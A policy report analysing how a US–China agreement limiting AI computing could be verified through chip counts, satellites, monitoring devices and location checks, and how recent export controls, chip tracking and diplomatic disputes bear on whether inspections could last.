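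Existing chips are harder to register. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centers it had located held only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, expect further work to trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

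If visits stopped, TSMC could keep reporting what it shipped, but nobody could track the chips after delivery or count those that Chinese factories made. The registry would become less reliable every month, much as the IAEA's knowledge of Iran's centrifuges did after 2021.

### Counting chips at declared sites

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech check that governments could start immediately. Inspectors visit a declared data center, count its chips, and set up cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labor and cannot monitor continuously.

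A count proves that the declared chips were in the building on the day of the visit. The agreement would have to specify who keeps the camera recordings between visits, because a host that stores them can withhold them, as Iran did.

Visiting inspectors would learn how the owner connects, powers and cools its chips, information that competitors would like to have. The inspectors would not need to see any models or customer data. The risk of revealing secrets is greater where a building also serves the armed forces. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), therefore advises governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware.

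MIRI's draft would allow fewer foreign visitors and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. This would make the agreement easier for generals to accept but limit human access at the sites a rival most wants to check. MIRI concedes that governments might consider it unfair to have different rules for different sites.

Inspectors who cannot visit a data center to count its chips could still ask staff to walk through the halls with a video camera, but this requires the host's cooperation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection as relatively established. The paper also suggests that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for later international agreements.

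### What satellites and power records can find

Satellites would keep working after inspectors left, and they are good at finding large data centers. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites look more ordinary, according to Koopmanschap and Barten:

| H100-equivalents | Power use | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
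| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study, whose image-recognition program found every data center above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the sites they look for may also be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

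Electricity records can help find possible AI sites, because data centers draw a high, steady load. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so the load alone does not identify an AI site. A government could also order utilities not to share their records. Aircraft can photograph buildings in more detail than satellites, but they need access to the country's airspace, and the parties to the Open Skies Treaty no longer have access to Russia's.

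These methods expose few new secrets, since rival states already watch each other from space. Each government would hold its own images and might not want to reveal their quality, even to support an accusation.

Remote methods also fall far short of what some proposals require. Satellites can reliably find only sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times MIRI's proposed limit of 16. To find smaller clusters, MIRI would use sales records, interviews and domestic police, all of which depend on the government whose compliance is in doubt.

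The gap may also grow. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if inspectors had to watch for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents today, they would have to watch for sites of about 1,100 in two years, which satellites would probably miss. This is one reason MIRI wants to restrict some AI research as well as chips.

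### When permitted and forbidden work look alike

A visitor to a data center cannot see whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) contrasts AI chips with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Chemical inspectors face a similar problem at ordinary factories, but they can sample and test the product.

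One of several technical replies to this objection is to wire the chips so that they are bad at the forbidden task. Chips that train a model together must exchange a lot of data, while chips that run a finished model can answer text requests over much slower connections. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

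They consider this approach especially promising, and engineers could probably build it with small changes to existing technology. However, it relies on current training methods and would lose much of its effect if developers learned to train models over slow links. The owner could also replace the cables if inspectors stopped coming.

Another reply is compute accounting. The owner declares what every chip did, inspectors verify as much of the declaration as they can, and both sides then calculate whether the unverified chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

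Suppose a data center runs 10,000 H100s for a 30-day month, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors verify 95 percent of those chip-hours, 360,000 go unverified. At half of the chips' rated speed, the owner could use them to perform about 6 × 10²³ calculations. Two such months would exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ calculations for training a model. Verifying 95 percent of a large site's chip-hours would therefore not be enough to enforce that limit.

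The remaining option is to turn the chips off. MIRI's draft requires this wherever inspectors cannot get enough assurance, and inspectors would then check that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same last resort when they conclude that governments can prevent violations at monitored sites. This solves the technical problem, but a government that has to shut down a profitable data center because a rival's inspectors are unsure has a strong reason to leave the agreement.

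### Devices that record what chips do

Compute accounting needs records that the owner cannot fake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also from July 2025, describes three places where equipment could collect them:

- Inside the chip: Security features that some AI chips already have could log which programs a chip runs.
- On the network: Taps on the cables could record the data that chips exchange.
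- On the power supply: Sensors could measure electricity use and other physical signs of activity.

Records made inside the chip could be the most precise, but they require the most trust in the chip's maker. New chip features might need help from Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese inspectors could therefore never be sure that an Nvidia chip had no hidden functions, and Americans would have the same doubt about Huawei's chips. Devices separate from the chip can use older, simpler components, which both sides could build together or test.

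*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for such a device, placed on the cables between a data center and the outside world. It computes a hash of everything that passes through, which is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the original data can compute the same hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash.

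The inspectors would receive only the hashes. The owner would keep the data and could watch the line that carries the hashes out, to make sure nothing else left with them. The inspectors could later pick some hashes at random and ask the owner to produce the matching data for a confidential check. With 3,200 picks, they would have a 96 percent chance of catching an owner who had misreported one record in a thousand.

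The device exposes very little, and neither the owner nor the inspectors have to trust the other's processors. It is meant to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving the data center unnoticed, but it does not stop the work itself, and it is effective only if every cable passes through it. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that someone is physically monitoring the building. If visits stopped, the device might keep sending hashes, but the inspectors could not be sure that the owner had not added another cable.

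They presented their work as a specification and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Research on power sensors has reached laboratory testing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip, made with equipment from the company Amodo Design. The recordings cover training, finished models in use and non-AI programs, and some include training hidden within work declared as serving customers. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also studies how to identify a chip's work from physical signals.

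A test in which the chip's owner tries to hide training is much more useful than one in which the owner is honest. But testing a single chip is very different from monitoring a hall of 100,000 chips whose owner can use a state's resources to deceive the sensors. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to tell from power use alone what such an owner's chips were doing.

Estimates of when these devices could be ready differ. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install some separate devices after several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart expect that one type of secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and check its activity, could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that states could probably get around all the technical methods until research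 makes substantial progress. These views are compatible because building a device takes less time than showing that a determined government cannot fool it.

### A shared facility for checking claims

A hash proves that a record has not changed, but not that the record describes permitted work. Someone still has to examine the data, and the owner will not want a rival to do it. Harack and colleagues propose that both governments build, maintain and secure a neutral data center for this purpose. A check could go as follows:

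1. Devices at the owner's data center record hashes of its programs, models and data.
2. The inspecting side chooses some of the hashes.
3. The owner sends the matching data to the neutral facility in encrypted form.
4. The facility confirms that the data match the hashes and reruns part of the work to see whether it gives the declared result.
5. It also runs tests to check whether the work followed the agreed rules.
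6. Both governments learn only whether the owner's claim holds.

The tests can be secret too. An American agency could examine a Chinese model without seeing it, and the Chinese developer would not learn which questions the agency asked. This would greatly ease the trade-off between transparency and security.

However, the most sensitive material from both countries would pass through one building. In the earlier inequality, B > p × L, good security makes p very small, but L could be the loss of a country's most advanced models. Each side's intelligence services would have strong reasons to try to break in, and would know that the other side's were trying too.

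No such facility is ready for use between rivals. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted computing infrastructure it needs "a tall order". The rerun is also difficult because AI systems do not always produce exactly the same output twice, so the facility must distinguish harmless variation from a false declaration. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

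A facility in a third country could stay open after inspectors had left both data centers, but it could not force anyone to send it data, and it could check only work that the owner's devices had recorded. If an owner stopped answering requests, the other side would know at once. That would be a clearer warning than a chip count that gradually goes out of date, although it would not reveal what the owner was doing.

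### What the proposals assume about politics

Scher and Thiergart say they assume substantial political will, meaning committed support from key decision-makers. This is reasonable for an engineering study, since without such support nobody would install the devices. But it leaves out the possibility that one side later loses the will. That ended inspections under New START, which both governments had supported in 2010.

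Harack and colleagues are more cautious. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, that the computing needed may fall rapidly, that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even those uses. None of these assumptions covers a government that stops cooperating once the system is running. They do recognize that the location of shared facilities affects how likely states think it is that someone will leave, and they say that their optimistic forecasts require political will.

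*Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts more weight on redundancy. It combines three kinds of equipment with whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and each country's own intelligence work. These six layers are largely independent, so a flaw in one kind of device need not affect the others. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation.

But the layers are much less independent politically. A government that expelled inspectors could also disconnect the network taps and power sensors, disable the reporting from its chips, and forbid its engineers to give interviews. A single decision could therefore cause five of the six layers to fail or weaken. A whistleblower might still get a message out, but only foreign intelligence would continue without the government's permission.

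MIRI's draft is the only one of these proposals written as a treaty, so its weak points are easier to see. Its Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and both countries would have to approve all proactive decisions, including challenge inspections. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own suspected site, which an accused government cannot do on its own under the chemical weapons treaty.

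MIRI says that the political will for its proposed agreement does not yet exist, and suggests building up to the agreement in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures. Koopmanschap and Barten say they consider only technical feasibility and do not examine how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

### The pattern in earlier treaties

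Andersson Sundén and colleagues started from past treaties instead of technology. At a research event in April 2026, they used a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that:

- States inspected each other directly in 95 percent of the bilateral cases. International bodies did the inspecting in 47 percent of the multilateral cases and 5 percent of the bilateral ones.
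- All ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and sensors came from bilateral treaties, as did all seven bans on hiding things from them.
- International inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom the parties sent themselves.

These figures describe what negotiators agreed, not how long the inspections lasted, so they cannot show whether international inspectors are harder to expel. They are also less useful as a guide to a US–China agreement than to a wider treaty. The paper recommends a new international inspectorate for a multilateral treaty, but countries in two-party agreements have usually inspected each other.

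The proposed inspectorate would have three layers. A global network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and other sites when something looked wrong or a member asked. Certain anomalies in the data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

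The paper predicts problems with staffing and speed. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap matters less for counting chips than for judging what they are doing. AI capabilities also change every 6 to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need constant revision. That requires regular meetings, which rivals often stop holding early in a quarrel.

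The network is modeled partly on the stations that listen for nuclear tests. Those stations can work from other countries, but most of the data on AI computing would come from utilities, companies and officials in the country under inspection, and they could stop supplying it. The automatic trigger for inspections has a similar limit, because the host country would still have to let the inspectors in.

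## Chip tracking and the state of US–China talks on AI

The United States can monitor many AI chips abroad without China's consent, because American companies design most of the best ones and can attach conditions to their sale. In 2026, Congress, the Commerce Department and Nvidia took steps to track these chips or restrict who may use them, mainly to keep China from obtaining them. Over the same period, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI.

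This kind of tracking is one-sided monitoring imposed by a seller or a government. It differs from verification because there is no agreement to check. China has not agreed to do without Nvidia's best chips, so smuggling one into Shenzhen breaks American law but no Chinese commitment. Tracking also lets American officials learn where chips are in Malaysia without telling Chinese officials anything about chips in Texas. New START's negotiators agreed on details as small as the inspectors' adhesive tape, but the buyer of a tracked chip can only accept the seller's terms or buy a different chip.

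### How location verification works

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip, because its signals are too weak to reach inside data centers and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how quickly the chip answers a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article from 2025, describes the method:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip.
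2. The chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, using a secret key stored in its hardware.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be.

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back. If t is the reply time in milliseconds, the distance d in kilometers must satisfy

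d ≤ 150 × t

Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. It cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. Cables and network equipment slow the signal, which makes a chip seem farther away than it is. An owner can add more delay but cannot shorten the signal's minimum travel time, so a distant chip cannot appear nearby as long as its key stays secret.

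The check does not reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing. This makes it less intrusive than most inspection methods, but also less informative. Near a border, the area where the chip could be may cover both countries. A slow reply might mean that someone has moved the chip or only that the network is busy. A chip that is switched off does not reply, and officials cannot tell whether it is broken, in storage or in the wrong country.

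The method seems cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, that the software update might cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

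Opponents worry more about security than cost. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems the chips power. The risk depends on the design, since a chip that only answers a signed request exposes less than one that accepts commands.

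### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House. The text introduced in Congress gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. An amendment published that August by the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed the department a year and asked for technology that was "feasible and appropriate". Another draft on the committee's site also accepted regular on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that control the chips.

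On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to add the act to the annual defense bill. Unnamed sources quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said his was the last approval the act needed from congressional leaders. Negotiators had not released the final text, and both houses still had to pass the bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

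Eastland reported that this version would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so companies may be able to comply without timing any signals. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users. The act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip.

### Nvidia's tracking tool

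The chip industry resisted the act for more than a year. In March 2026 its trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in an MIT Technology Review interview relayed by Infobae that Nvidia's staff had told him privately the company could meet the requirements. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

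On November 30, 2026, Nvidia changed its public position and said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows which chips they have and where, so that American export officials can audit them. The requirement covers companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*. A few days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in Congress about how advanced chips had reached China.

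Fleet Intelligence is a program that customers install on their servers. It collects data about the chips without changing how they run and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. On the two newest generations of chips, it also checks each chip's identity cryptographically, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia has not explained how it will determine where chips are during an audit or when the requirement will begin.

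CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool now covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. This figure doesn't include the chips that the new requirement will add.

Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. These visits resemble on-site inspections, but Nvidia's revenue depends on the companies it would be inspecting. Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

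### Export controls and rented computing

Location checks cannot stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that stays in Malaysia. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026),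 citing TechCrunch, reports that the limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 chips. The rule gave data centers already above the limit 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

Satellites could not enforce this limit, because 750 rented chips might occupy only a small part of a building. The rule relies on paperwork instead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centers check who owns their customers, and to treat missing information as a warning sign.

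The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. US authorities are investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed denies diverting chips, but the Commerce Department put it on its Entity List of restricted companies on November 23, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

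The department's legal power to regulate rented computing is uncertain. It previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress is considering legislation that would give the department clear authority, and Nvidia says it supports such a law.

American policy on direct sales to China has been less consistent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of license applications for certain chips, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. The rule limited sales of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese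 buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to sell there. Another measure in line for the defense bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

### The dispute over the H20

Chinese officials objected to chip tracking before the United States had required it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. According to Transformer, the Chip Security Act appeared to have contributed to these concerns. That same month, a White House plan called for exploring location verification on advanced chips.

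Nvidia replied that its chips had "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes this slogan and argues that the act is compatible with it. Measuring a chip's reply time requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch.

But the Action Fund goes too far when it says the act forbids these features. The clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch. A company could still add one, and a later law could require it. Foster has already announced a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to confirm it has a license before it could connect.

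China also cannot confirm Nvidia's denial by examining the chips it uses, and reports of secret tracking make the denial harder to accept. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) notes that Washington had reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers. Trackers reportedly placed in shipments are not evidence of a backdoor in the chips, but that distinction would give a Chinese security official little reassurance.

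The regulator may also have had commercial motives. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and public doubts about Nvidia's products help achieve that. The security concern could still be genuine, and any later negotiator would have to address it whether or not it is.

### Whether tracking helps or harms mutual verification

Chip tracking could help prepare for an agreement by showing which checks work outside a laboratory. Smugglers can make a lot of money by defeating the checks, so they will test them harder than most researchers can. Officials would also learn how often honest customers' chips fail to respond and how many false alarms an agency can investigate.

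If suppliers start tracking chips at delivery, a future registry could also use their records instead of reconstructing years of sales.

Rivals have also come to accept one-sided monitoring in the past. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, but by the early 1970s the two governments were relying on their own satellites to verify arms agreements. They could see that both benefited from this monitoring without having to trust each other's motives.

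The precedent is weaker than it seems, because both superpowers had satellites and neither had to install the other's equipment. Chip tracking gives information to only one side, through hardware the other side has bought. American politicians also describe its purpose in hostile terms. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman welcomed the November rule by saying that the best chips were not for sale to "our foremost enemy".

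A Chinese official who has watched Washington use location data to cut off supplies will expect it to use data from an agreed device in the same way. In the earlier inequality, B > p × L, this raises p, China's estimate of the chance that the United States will exploit what it learns. Iraq had similar suspicions of UN inspectors in the 1990s.

Tracking may also drive buyers toward chips it does not cover. Transformer reports the argument that foreign governments could come to distrust tracked chips and turn to competitors such as Huawei. If China moves to its own chips, its data centers will no longer use the hardware on which American tracking has been tested.

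Even if chip tracking worked, it would only partly help verify a mutual agreement. Export officials mainly want to know that a chip is not in China, and locating it to within 1,500 kilometers can be enough. Under a mutual agreement, inspectors would have to show that a chip is in a particular Chinese or American building. Reply times are far too imprecise for that, so inspectors would still need cameras, visits or other checks at the site.

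On balance, tracking will probably help the engineering of verification more than the politics. Suspicion will fall most heavily on features inside American chips, and less on separate devices that both sides could build together. A mutual version would have to put landmark servers in both countries, cover Chinese chips as well as American ones, and give both governments the results. The current American measures do none of this and were not intended to.

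### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed on two arrangements for AI at their Washington summit in September 2026. The first is what the Chinese foreign ministry called a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The second is a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with its next meeting planned for November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described the same arrangements but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

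Neither arrangement is very specific. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Associated Press called the Chinese statement "light on details" (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

The channel could still be useful if, for example, AI agents released by an American company accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure and Washington wanted to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers serve a similar purpose, but the agreements behind them define what each side must report, such as long-range missile launches. Under the AI channel as described so far, a government that stayed silent would not clearly be breaking a promise.

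The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, 2026). Xinhua's sentence does not mention military decisions, so it does not by itself confirm the commitment Bessent described.

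Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

According to news reports, the September and November statements include no inspections, exchange of data about chips or data centers, or other verification. Chip tracking could not verify the military commitment, because a chip's location does not show whether an officer approved a strike. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest start on sharing technical knowledge, but neither side would have to reveal its test results.

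Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But the talks have continued during the dispute over chips. The American rule on rented computing took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. China went ahead with the meeting, although it had suspended other talks because of Taiwan in 2022 and 2024.

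## How a US–China agreement on AI computing could lose its inspections

Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on the day a new American chip rule took effect, but China had no inspections to call off in protest. To see what a quarrel would do to inspections if they existed, suppose that the two countries sign an agreement in 2027 with these terms:

- Each side declares every data center above 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.
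- Each side accepts 18 visits a year from the other's inspectors, the number in New START.
- Twice a year, they exchange counts of the chips at each declared site.
- A commission with one delegation from each country meets every three months to settle disputes.
- Neither side trains a model with more than 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it had on record, used about this many.

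Each government could use the chip counts to work out how quickly the other could exceed the training limit. The agreement would probably lose its parts one at a time, as New START did, in an order that depended on the dispute.

### A Taiwan crisis

In a dispute over Taiwan, the commission would probably stop first. After Nancy Pelosi visited the island in 2022, China canceled meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the US and Chinese armed forces use to discuss safety at sea, but it did not end the agreement (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). Missing a meeting is an easy form of protest because a government can do it at once and return later with the agreement still in place.

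Visits might stop next. The same announcement suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants and on legal assistance in criminal cases, which shows that Beijing was willing to interrupt practical work between officials as well as talks. Chip counts would probably last longest, since officials can send them without hosting inspectors. Russia stopped New START inspections before it stopped sending data.

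China still links Taiwan to the rest of its relationship with the United States. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States had to keep acting properly on Taiwan or risk setbacks, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

In a blockade or a war, unlike after a diplomatic protest, both sides would probably stop the inspection visits and the chip counts together. A list of a country's largest data centers is also a list of targets, and Iran's behavior shows how strongly a government that expects an attack resists supplying such a list.

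### New export controls

If Washington tightened its export controls, the chip counts would probably become unreliable first. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that trade data were consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An honest Chinese count would include any smuggled chips, and American investigators could use it to find the buyers. China might therefore keep sending counts but leave those chips out.

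Iran has also been selective, admitting inspectors to the Bushehr power plant while refusing to report on its enriched uranium, the information it most fears others will use. A US–China agreement could forbid using chip counts to enforce export rules, but China would have no way to check that American officials obeyed. Russia likewise could not check whether NATO allies were passing Open Skies images to Washington.

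The commission might keep meeting but settle little. In 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated the Americans' concern about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap".

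However, export controls may do less damage than a Taiwan crisis. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November 2026 rule, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, but the summit went ahead. Trump had also put off tougher chip limits, saying he did not want to insult China just before arriving.

### A spying accusation

After a spying accusation, the host would probably bar particular inspectors before it stopped the visits. Iran barred particular IAEA inspectors in 2023 and 2025. A host that accused an inspector of photographing a network diagram could refuse that person a visa and still say it welcomed inspections. The other government would probably expel an inspector in return. Few people know how to inspect a data center, so both sides could soon be making far fewer than 18 visits.

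Chemical inspections continued after Russian officers tried to hack the OPCW in 2018, but most chemical plants hold little that would help an enemy. A data center may hold a finished AI model, which a thief could copy and use immediately. In the earlier inequality, B > p × L, L is already very large for such a data center, and an accusation raises p.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that the new US–China channel for AI incidents could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Inspections would reveal much more than incident reports.

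A spying case can also lead to new export controls. Head Topics reported that a scandal at Nvidia in November 2026, involving an alleged Chinese spy, came only weeks before the Trump administration's new chip rule. Under the hypothetical agreement, the two governments could then be arguing about inspectors and chip counts at the same time.

### A new president

A new American president could end the whole agreement at once, much as Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal. If the president neglected the agreement instead, the commission would probably stop first, because a new administration has to appoint a delegation and decide what that delegation may concede.

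This happened to the talks on AI after 2024. In November 2024, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that it "didn't seem particularly interested". American officials explored reviving talks on an emergency channel in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. The gap of about 18 months did little visible harm because the two sides had no inspections to schedule.

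The current improvement in relations also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so an agreement signed in mid-2027 would be in force for only about a year and a half before the presidency changed hands.

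### How quickly chip counts go out of date

If inspections stop for any of these reasons, inspectors' knowledge goes out of date even if nobody moves a chip, because each country keeps installing new ones. Suppose that inspectors have seen every chip on the day access ends, and that installed computing power then grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, the total is gᵗ times as large. The old chips make up at most 1/gᵗ of it, so the share that nobody has inspected is at least

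1 − 1/gᵗ

At an illustrative g of 2.5, this is 37 percent after six months. The latest estimate, made by Epoch AI in November 2026 and based partly on chip sales, is that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over the previous year. An Epoch AI dataset from January gave a higher average growth factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

| Growth per year (g) | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
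|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18% | 33% | 56% |
| 2.5 | 37% | 60% | 84% |
| 2.6 | 38% | 62% | 85% |
| 3.3 | 45% | 70% | 91% |

China suspended high-level military talks with the United States for about 15 months after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. If a similar dispute stopped inspections for that long, and computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, at least 70 percent of computing power would be uninspected by the end of the dispute.

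The share would be higher if the calculation accounted for owners retiring old chips and for the sites that 18 visits a year would have missed from the start. The calculation also assumes steady growth, but according to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown by about 2.5 times a year since.

The biggest weakness of these figures is that they are worldwide, and the United States and China are unlikely to grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese data center in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects that it will reach 141,000 in early 2028. At that pace it would grow roughly 1.5 times a year, the lowest rate in the table. One site is a poor guide to a whole country, but Huawei is also short of the fast memory its chips need. Another Epoch AI analysis estimates that even if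 Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

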